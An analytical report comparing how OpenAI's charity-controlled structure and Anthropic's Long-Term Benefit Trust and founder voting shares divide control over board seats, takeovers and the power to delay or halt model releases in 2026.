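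The rule on voting stock makes an exception for another class, Class B. Under that rule, the company doesn't have to ask the Foundation before authorizing more Class B stock or issuing it to pay for acquisitions. The exception would hardly be necessary if Class B holders had no vote on directors, so they can probably vote to remove them. If so, a large acquisition paid for in Class B stock would reduce the Foundation's share of those votes, but it would not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors.

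A stock market listing would raise similar questions. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026 without setting a date. Selling ordinary shares to the public would not cancel the Class N stock, and Anthropic has already listed its shares even though a trust elects most of its board. But banks or large investors might ask for simpler terms before buying, as investors did in 2024. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Foundation's powers will survive a listing.

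Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups. They have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI has disclosed the risks of its governance. They argue that investors would be buying into a company whose controlling charity must put its mission ahead of the share price. The more common complaint is that the charity does too little with its power. Both can be true, because a right that the Foundation rarely uses is still a risk to investors who cannot predict when it will use it.

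The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's stated mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. That gives the state time to object or go to court, but the MOU does not require the state's approval for these changes.

These protections prevent outside investors from amending away the Foundation's rights, diluting them with new voting shares or buying enough ordinary stock to choose the board. They offer much less protection if the company's own directors want to weaken those rights, because most of the people who would have to approve the change for the Foundation also sit on the company's board.

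### Nine people on both boards

By October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website's assessment of the first year under the MOU. Nine of them also make up the company's board. The table shows who sits on each board, along with the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain listed in early September, shortly before Paul Christiano joined.

| Foundation director | Role on the company's board | Commercial tie listed |
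|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair | Director | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Director | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Director | Runs the bank Nubank, a customer |
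| Robin Vince | Director | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | None |
| Zico Kolter | Observer, no vote | None |
| Paul Christiano | Observer, no vote | Joined after the list |

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026, when OpenAI was considering an IPO in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, on 9 September. From 2017 to 2021, he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. The Foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs.

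Christiano's appointment gives the Foundation a director who is willing to criticize the company in public. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relays in Ukrainian a post in which Christiano wrote that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI in the near future. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to bring that risk down to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it considerably.

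Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a United States government body that evaluates AI models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so that he does not judge OpenAI or its rivals for the government while he helps to oversee OpenAI. The recusal does not restrict his work for the Foundation.

Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before the MOU's deadline for "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which was a year after the restructuring. If "current" means a director who was already serving when OpenAI signed, a newcomer does not meet the condition. OpenAI's website had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which fits that reading. But Delaware asked only for two directors who did not sit on the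 company's board, and the *OpenAI Report Card*, though otherwise harshly critical, accepts that Christiano met California's requirement as well.

The overlap is similar under either reading. Moving one of the ten existing directors off the company's board would have left eight of ten on both boards, and adding Christiano left nine of 11. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, six votes can replace the company's directors. Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine directors who sit on both boards to join them in voting to remove their colleagues or themselves.

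OpenAI says the charity and the company share directors to keep the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know more about its models than a separate charity board would, and they can deal with a problem before it becomes a dispute between two organizations. Two boards with different members could also give conflicting instructions in an emergency.

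But control by a separate body is useful mainly when that body disagrees with the company, and having nine directors on both boards makes disagreement unlikely. The nine owe their duties to the mission and the public when they act for the Foundation, but when they act for the company they must also consider shareholders' money on everything except safety and security. These duties could conflict over the staff, technology and other services that the company must give the Foundation for free. If the two organizations cannot agree on how much the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. A generous decision could cost the company money, and the nine would be on both sides of the negotiation.

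To manage this, the MOU provides for annual training on the directors' separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so an employee of the company helps teach its directors when to put the charity first. Training may help directors notice a conflict, but they still have to act on it.

Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the nine directors felt loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove them would be nearly meaningless as a check and would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unwanted takeover bid from Elon Musk. Protection from a takeover could still be good for safety if the buyer were reckless, but it would protect the current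 directors whether or not they were careful.

Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial somewhat supports the worry that the Foundation has taken a narrow view of its role. Asked about the Foundation's safety research staff, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was right that the Foundation does not need its own laboratory, but it still has to check what the company tells it. In early September 2026, it had no chief executive and, as far as was publicly known, no staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

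### The directors' outside interests

Documents from Musk's lawsuit led critics to question some of the directors' other investments. The *OpenAI Report Card* alleges "a pattern of self-dealing" and gives three main examples:

- **Cerebras:** OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with this chip company about two months after the MOU. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally held shares in Cerebras.
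- **Helion Energy:** OpenAI has been in talks to buy power from this fusion company, in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion.
- **Sierra:** Taylor runs this company, which is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", while chairing both of OpenAI's boards.

These are allegations of conflicts of interest, not findings that anyone broke the law. OpenAI may have needed Cerebras' chips and paid a fair price for them. Whether a deal like this is proper depends largely on whether the directors with a stake disclosed it and stayed out of the decision, and whether the other directors compared the offer with alternatives. The MOU requires OpenAI to have robust conflict-of-interest policies, but it had not published the details of its policy by September, according to Not For Private Gain.

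OpenAI considers Taylor and D'Angelo independent directors. In June 2026, its website described every member of the Foundation's board as independent except Altman, the company's chief executive. The MOU requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, or have a relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides who has such a relationship.

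If OpenAI counts Vélez and Vince as independent, eight of the nine company directors would pass its test. If any commercial tie on Not For Private Gain's list disqualified a director, only three would be independent, two short of a majority. That second test is too strict, since a bank that buys ChatGPT for its staff has little reason to care whether OpenAI releases a model in March or June. A large personal stake in a supplier is more serious. Altman reportedly holds no shares in OpenAI, which removes one financial reason to favor growth, but someone who owns part of a chip or power company may still gain when OpenAI builds more data centers.

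The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman has holdings worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also reports that the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation and that ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine his dealings before a listing.

### The case for the bargain

The attorneys general compared the new structure with OpenAI's December 2024 plan, under which the charity would have lost control. Jennings' office spent more than a year on its review and hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. It wanted the safety mission to come ahead of the company's financial interests, and the nonprofit to stay in control and be treated fairly in the exchange. Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security".

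OpenAI presented the new structure as a way to give the charity control and resources. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would control the new company and become a significant shareholder in it. The shareholding matters because a controlling charity with no money could choose directors but do little else for its mission. After the deal closed, Taylor said the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

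Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The two sides disagree partly because they compare the outcome with different starting points. The charity kept much more than it would have under the 2024 plan, but it gave up the direct management and the claim on profits above the caps that it had before the restructuring.

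The best thing the attorneys general achieved is probably a rule in the company's certificate of incorporation. Under the terms that the Delaware Department of Justice published, directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any others. In the earlier example, a delay cost shareholders $5 billion and prevented $20 billion of expected harm. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could give that loss a lot of weight, but OpenAI's directors cannot count it as a loss to shareholders.

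However, a director could bring some of it back by arguing that OpenAI needs the $5 billion to stay ahead of less careful rivals, so losing the money would harm the mission. People outside the boardroom would find it hard to tell whether that judgment was honest or just convenient.

The rule also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Bracy and Aguilar note that the company's certificate does not define the phrase. Holding back a model that could help attackers break into computer systems clearly counts, but it is less clear whether spending less on safety research to build a larger data center does. If the directors treat that as an ordinary budget question, they may weigh the shareholders' interests again.

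### The missing word "safely"

The rule requires directors to follow the mission, so it matters that safety disappeared from the mission statement in the charity's 2024 tax filing. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) found that every earlier filing mentioned safety, although the wording changed. In the earliest filings, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, and by 2021 it planned to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself.

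Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argued that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither organization's mission explicitly mentioned it. OpenAI pointed to its plan to pursue the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI, and said the words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

Ebrahim's concern about accountability is reasonable, but a tax filing is the wrong place to look for the directors' legal duties. The MOU ties the mission to the charity's certificate of incorporation and requires the company to have the same mission. Jennings' office described that mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The rule on safety decisions is also in the company's certificate, and would be difficult to change there without the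 Foundation's approval.

OpenAI must also publish its Charter, whose principles are supposed to guide how the company carries out the mission. They include long-term safety and a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But the promise is not in the company's certificate, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to legally bind the company.

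The 2024 filing also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which the charity had used to describe its work since 2016. This change got less attention. OpenAI can reasonably say that building safe AGI is still part of its plan, but it would have a harder time restoring this phrase now that investors hold ordinary stock with no cap on their profits.

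## How a trust and the founders share control of Anthropic

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no stake in Anthropic's profits, elect most of its directors. The seven co-founders, whose ordinary shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, have a majority of the votes on most other questions that go to shareholders. Anthropic told investors that no public company offers a direct precedent for this arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

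### A trust with a purpose but no beneficiaries

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve an aim and don't owe payments to anyone. The design that Morley and colleagues helped draw up gives the trust the same aim as Anthropic, to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In a family trust, the trustees look after property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Humanity gains if the LTBT's trustees do their work well, but no member of the public can demand anything from them.

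The trustees' purpose includes shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic told investors that the trustees are independent enough "to ensure we are striking this balance appropriately", meaning the balance between shareholders, people affected by the company, and its public benefit. OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' interests when they decide a safety issue, whereas Anthropic's trustees are supposed to see that directors weigh them. In the earlier example, where a delay costing $5 billion prevented $20 billion of expected harm, a trustee could in good faith give the $5 billion some weight. This role may also explain why Anthropic did not use an ordinary charity, which would have struggled to justify looking after investors.

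Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search of about a year, according to the company's 2023 announcement. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees in office elect new ones. Short terms make it easy for the trustees to drop a colleague who does the job badly, but also one who keeps disagreeing with them.

The trustees must be financially disinterested. Their one special share pays no dividend, and they cannot sell it. They can take a fee for their time, as long as the amount does not depend on Anthropic's performance. A trustee who supported holding back a model would lose no money if the share price fell, unlike an employee with $10 million in stock.

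The trust gained its power over the board in stages, starting with one director in 2023. In May 2025 it appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, cited Hastings' leadership experience, philanthropy and interest in AI's effects on society (Advanced Television, *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025).

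On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority. The company had promised to reach that point by September 2027. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who writes about the trust on the online forum LessWrong, asked whether the trust really elected a majority and answered "Kinda". Anthropic's prospectus, published that autumn, gave another reason to doubt that it did.

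### The seventh director

The trust's special stock fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, which is the number most accounts give, including The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But the trust can fill only three of those seats by itself, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. For the fourth, it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

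| Seats | Who fills them | Can the trust remove the director by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | Yes |
| 1 | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | No |
| 3 | Other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority | No |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board, hold two of the three seats in the last row.

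If the trust and the founders disagree, each side can count on three directors at most, and the seventh, whom neither side can pick alone, casts the deciding vote. A director acceptable to both may well be sensible and fair, but probably won't have a record of pressing for slower releases over management's objections.

The nominating and corporate governance committee limits the trust's majority, and the founders' influence over the committee depends on an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq treats a listed company as "controlled" if one holder has more than half of the votes for directors, and it excuses controlled companies from some requirements. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the board. KSL reported that Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee, which Nasdaq would otherwise expect to consist of independent directors.

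Anthropic uses the exemption only for its nominating committee, though it could use it more widely. A majority of its directors are independent of management, as are all members of its audit and pay committees, according to Financial Express. The exemption still matters because the nominating committee has a say in who casts the deciding vote.

### Five classes of shares

The rest of the arrangement depends on Anthropic's shares, which come in five classes. NDTV Profit and Financial Express set out their terms.

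| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and founders and staff with ordinary shares | One per share, adding up to 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from one share | None |
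| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the directors described above, from one share | None |

Anthropic's Class N stock has almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, which lets OpenAI's charity choose the whole board. It lets a partner own part of Anthropic without helping to govern it. If the partner sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A and gain a vote. This spreads the 49.9% over more shares but does not reduce the founders' 50.1%.

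New shares do not dilute the founders' or the trust's votes. Anthropic could double its ordinary shares to pay for data centers, and Founder LLC would still cast 50.1% of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation's share of ordinary votes, by contrast, shrinks as OpenAI raises money.

Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to cast the whole 50.1%. Any four members can therefore control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote.

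The seven also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, 241 to 245 million each, counting some stock options and other awards. They hold about a tenth of the company, so these shares add roughly 5 percentage points to their share of the vote. When all seven agree, they cast about 55% of the votes.

Anthropic's listing gave its chief executive less power than SpaceX's gave Elon Musk. The Amodei siblings have two of the seven votes and need two more for a majority. But the group has stayed together since before it founded the company, and its members have agreed on the important questions for so long that they may not restrain one another much.

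Founder LLC can also shrink, because a founder loses membership by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The special voting power begins to expire only when two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain. If four founders left and nobody succeeded them, the remaining three would still direct 50.1% of the votes. Two of those three could outvote the third and so control most shareholder decisions for years.

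Under the rule on selling shares, a founder who gets rid of too much of their financial interest loses a vote, whereas trustees must not have one at all. The rule keeps the founders committed to the company, but it also keeps them exposed to the financial cost of a safety delay. They have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity, but if their holdings were worth $150 billion, they would still keep $30 billion between them.

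### A proposal, a takeover and a dismissal

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish a yearly count of the models it delayed after safety tests. Suppose also that shareholders have 1,000 votes, 501 held by Founder LLC and 499 by Class A shares. If four of the seven founders oppose the proposal, Founder LLC casts all 501 votes against it, and it fails even if every Class A share supports it, including those of the other three founders. If four founders support the proposal, it passes even if every Class A share opposes it.

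A proposal to release models faster would meet the same obstacle. The arrangement blocks shareholder pressure for either more or less caution, so its effect on safety depends on what four founders think. Most shareholder proposals at American companies are only advisory, but a high vote can embarrass a board into acting. At Anthropic, the board could dismiss even a large vote against it by ordinary shareholders as a minority view.

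A takeover bidder who bought every ordinary share except the founders' would own about nine-tenths of the company but cast only about 45% of the votes. The bidder could not elect any directors, because Founder LLC would decide the elections for three seats and the trust has rights over the other four. A merger normally needs the approval of both the shareholders and the board. The founders could block it in the shareholder vote, as could the four directors from the trust's side on the board if they voted together.

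Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could refuse a high takeover offer for the sake of the public, according to Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, in an Associated Press report. He contrasted this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk unfit to run the platform, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that, in Gadinis' view, refusing it would have breached their duties. If Anthropic's directors refused such an offer and the bidder tried to vote them out, the company's special shares would protect them.

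Protection from takeovers helps safety if the likely buyers are less careful than the people in charge. Anthropic has long worried about advanced AI falling into authoritarian hands, and a hostile buyer with enough money could be a government's ally or a reckless rival. But the same protection would also shield careless managers already running the company, because ordinary investors could sell their shares but could not replace the management.

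Dismissing Dario Amodei would be harder than the trust's majority suggests. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. Only the board could. If all seven directors voted and a simple majority was enough, four would have to agree, so if the three directors elected with the founders' votes opposed the dismissal, all four of the others would have to support it.

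If the seventh director refuses to vote to dismiss Dario Amodei, the trustees could replace all three directors they control and still have only three votes. To replace the seventh, they would need the committee on which Amodei's sister Daniela sits. If the seventh director abstained, Dario Amodei would also stay in office, because a 3–3 tie would not dismiss him. Managers make the everyday decisions unless the board stops them, so a divided board generally helps the managers.

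Gadinis similarly concluded that the trust cannot make everyday decisions for the directors or managers. He said trustees who disagreed would have to go to the trouble of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority".

Anthropic regards some of this difficulty as a strength. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported its general counsel's assurance that OpenAI's 2023 crisis could not happen at Anthropic. The assurance had some basis, because the trust had no power to dismiss anyone and had not chosen most of the directors at the time. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, agreed that stability was the aim, but told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there. Directors chosen by the trust would have duties to shareholders, but they would also keep in mind who had chosen them and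 why.

Hadfield's answer has held up better. By 2026 the board, which included four directors from the trust's side, could legally have dismissed Amodei, but only if all four agreed. It would then have faced much the same threats from staff and suppliers as OpenAI's directors did. Anthropic made a sudden dismissal less likely, but partly by making any dismissal less likely, including one the trustees had good reasons to want.

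### Who can change the arrangement

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called the design an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic reasonably argued that trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or capricious, and that without this provision a mistake in the design could last forever.

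Critics on LessWrong worried that investors with enough votes could abolish the trust that was supposed to restrain them. They asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and promise to announce any important change to the trust promptly. One of them later examined the share of votes needed and tentatively concluded that it was reasonable, though it was hard to tell from public documents which investors could vote.

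Before the listing, the Financial Times reported that holders of 85% of shareholders' voting power could remove the trust. Under the share structure in the prospectus, an 85% rule would let the founders veto removal through Founder LLC, which has 50.1% of the votes, because all Class A shares together have only 49.9%. To remove the trust, Founder LLC would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of all Class A votes.

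thezvi, who went through the prospectus in detail, described an easier route, in which the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Founders and employees would struggle to reach 85% of the general vote unless staff owned most of the Class A shares. The explanation may be Class E, which gives employees votes on a few matters and no money, and would make sense as a way to consult them on changes of this kind. The 85% figure is therefore safer to treat as a description of the trust before the listing than as the rule for a listed Anthropic.

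Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, wrote that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties. That makes a quick change under pressure unlikely. But if thezvi is right about who those parties are, the trust is now well protected from investors but less so from the people it oversees.

Founders and employees have strong reasons to care about the mission, and they know more about the models than anyone outside the company. They also have the most to lose if a delay hurts the share price. In 2023, OpenAI staff reversed a decision of the nonprofit's board by threatening to leave. Anthropic staff who sided with the founders could overrule the trust by vote, without needing such a threat.

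Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T stock. KSL reported that if someone not bound by the mission acquired the stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This is a weak substitute for the trust because the new holder, much like the lenders who took control of MPower Financing, would choose most of the people who interpret those provisions.

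The founders' special share will also end eventually, which should strengthen the trust. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors whom Founder LLC now elects, and the founders would lose their current hold on the nominating committee.

At that point the board would divide into three groups of similar size, probably two, two and three on a board of seven. Directors would serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. If the three seats that ordinary shareholders elect were spread evenly across the groups, an investor would have to win three annual elections in a row to fill all three seats. Delaware law also normally allows shareholders to remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct.

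Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards this century because investors want to hold every director to account each year. Anthropic's staggered board would slow a hostile investor once the founders no longer had a majority to stop one. It would also protect a complacent director for up to three years, though the trust can remove its own directors, which should reduce that problem for the seats it controls.

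### How independent the trustees are

The trustees seem fairly independent of Anthropic's investors. They own no stake in the company, investors do not choose them, and investors have little chance of removing them without the founders' support. It is harder to judge how independent the trustees are of the founders.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such important decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Trustees choose their own successors, so the founders' influence should fade with each replacement. But people often choose successors like themselves, and if the first trustees got on well with management, they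 may appoint others who do.

The trust was slow to fill vacancies in its early years. Two of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, left in December 2023 and April 2024. For a time in 2024, the trust had not replaced either of them or filled a vacant seat on the company's board. With three trustees in office, two could have formed a majority. The vacancies do not prove that anyone interfered with the trust, but a trust that leaves its own seats empty is less able to notice problems at a fast-growing company.

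New members have since joined, including Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, who became a trustee on 21 October 2026, four weeks before the listing. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* lists Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, among his fellow trustees. All three have reputations of their own and do not need Anthropic's approval to find work, which probably protects their independence better than any clause in the trust agreement.

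It is less certain that the trustees could recognize a dangerous model. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the expertise the trust is meant to have, but none of Shah, Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs is known mainly for work on it. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Hastings and Narasimhan, its choices for the company's board, fit that description too. Both have run large companies and would be strong choices for the board of an ordinary technology company.

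Experienced executives may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, and companies in Narasimhan's industry routinely test products for years before selling them. He also sits on the board's safety and risk committee. But directors without technical training depend heavily on what management tells them about a model, one of the problems OpenAI's directors said they had with Altman.

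The trustees also depend on management for information. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would get advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. According to CNA, the trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society. The trustees can use this notice to object and their advisory role to ask questions, but neither gives them a veto. Their strongest response to bad news would still be to replace three directors and hope that the seventh director agreed with them.

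The trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director or openly opposed management. They may have changed minds in private, and a trust that works well would rarely need to dismiss anyone. But the record would look the same if the trustees had agreed with everything or had not known enough to disagree. Anthropic could help outsiders judge whether the trust is effective by publishing what the trustees advised on major decisions and whether the company's leaders followed the advice.

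Anthropic has a better argument in its founders' conduct. Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter when he worked there, according to TIME, and he and his co-founders left over how OpenAI was developing AI. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In its prospectus, it cited its decision to forgo image and video generators, which could have made money, and use the computing power for research and safety. This is some evidence of restraint, but Anthropic's research includes making its models more capable, so the decision may also have been good business.

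The prospectus shows that the trust can stop the founders from choosing the board alone. But as long as at least three founders stay, the trust cannot choose a majority of the board without the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. The founders therefore gave up less control than Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* suggested in 2023, when it described them as giving up control of the board to experts with little to gain financially.

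## Who can delay or stop a model, and what happened in 2026

Choosing directors is a slow way to influence the release of a model. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had a critical level of hacking ability. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did, and it planned to release the model soon. A body that can only replace directors would struggle to act within those 25 days. The OpenAI Foundation has a committee that can halt a release directly, whereas Anthropic's trust has to work through the company's board.

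### From risk assessment to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and chief executive Sam Altman or a substitute decides, according to Stokel-Walker. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can still stop the release.

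The committee's powers date from September 2024, a year before the restructuring. The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and that it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI's MOU with the California Attorney General preserved these powers. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets OpenAI's own release standards.

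Under the MOU, the committee would also get "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the company and the Foundation. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt because a release cannot go ahead until the committee acts. If the company wanted to release a model on Friday and the committee could not meet until Monday, a power to halt would come too late to prevent the release. The MOU's wording suggests that releases need the committee's approval, but the Preparedness Framework leaves the decision with the chief executive, and OpenAI has not published the contract.

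The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, which matters because a model can do damage while the company is still training or testing it. The MOU mentions halting only in connection with releases, but a pause in training is also a safety measure, so the committee could probably order one.

The best available evidence that the committee uses its power is testimony from its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Kolter said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its questions or requests for data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or whether they came before the restructuring. These details matter because a two-day delay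 to finish a test would be much weaker evidence of the committee's power than a two-month delay that annoyed customers.

### What counts as a safety decision

OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, so the definition of these issues determines when directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general define "safety and security issues" to include all actions and decisions that members of the Safety and Security Committee take in that role. This definition is partly circular, because an issue counts as a safety issue if the committee acts on it.

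The circularity could help a determined committee. If directors treated a cut in safety research as an ordinary budget question, the committee could take it up and bring it under the rule. But if the committee ignored the cut, the company's directors would decide whether the rule applied. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the committee reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. The contract is a good test of the boundary because it raises both safety and commercial questions.

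In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", well beyond threats to human existence. That would include a chatbot that damages people's mental health as well as a model that helps someone make a weapon. This broad scope keeps shareholders' interests out of more decisions, but it also gives a small committee much more to review.

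The rule applies to the company's directors and the SSC's members, but most safety decisions never reach either group. An engineer may have to decide whether to stop a suspicious test when stopping it would delay a launch by a week. The rule can influence that choice only if the directors turn it into instructions for staff. It is also unclear whether the rule applies to Altman when he approves a release, because he sits on the board but makes that decision as chief executive.

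### Anthropic's policy and its changes

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and assigns them an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model is too risky, Anthropic does not release it until suitable safeguards are in place. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite it.

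In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it had a model at ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, in May 2025. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy by then described the abilities that would call for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that in October 2024 it had changed how the levels worked. A company should be able to correct a policy it wrote when it knew less, but its promises offer little protection if it can revise them before they become inconvenient.

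Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original pledge could have forced Anthropic to pause while its rivals carried on. The new policy removes that risk when the race is close, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

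The best defense of the change is that a pause prevents less harm when rivals do not join it. Anthropic's trustees could have accepted this argument in good faith, but they are not publicly known to have approved or opposed the change, and directors from the trust's side did not become a majority of the board until April.

### Who could stop a launch at Anthropic

Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, but it is part of the company's own board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who called the trust a gamble on its trustees' character, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for the board to decide on releases.

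| Body | Belongs to | Known power over a release | May consider shareholders' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC | OpenAI's charity | Can halt it | No |
| Safety and risk committee | Anthropic's board | No explicit power to halt it | Yes |
| LTBT | Itself, as a separate trust | Can advise, and can replace three directors without anyone's consent | Yes |

Anthropic's full board could presumably order management to hold back a model, as most companies' boards could. The trust has less direct influence because it acts through the board's membership, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concluded from the prospectus. To stop a launch that managers wanted, the trustees would have to learn about it in time and persuade the seventh director as well as the three they control.

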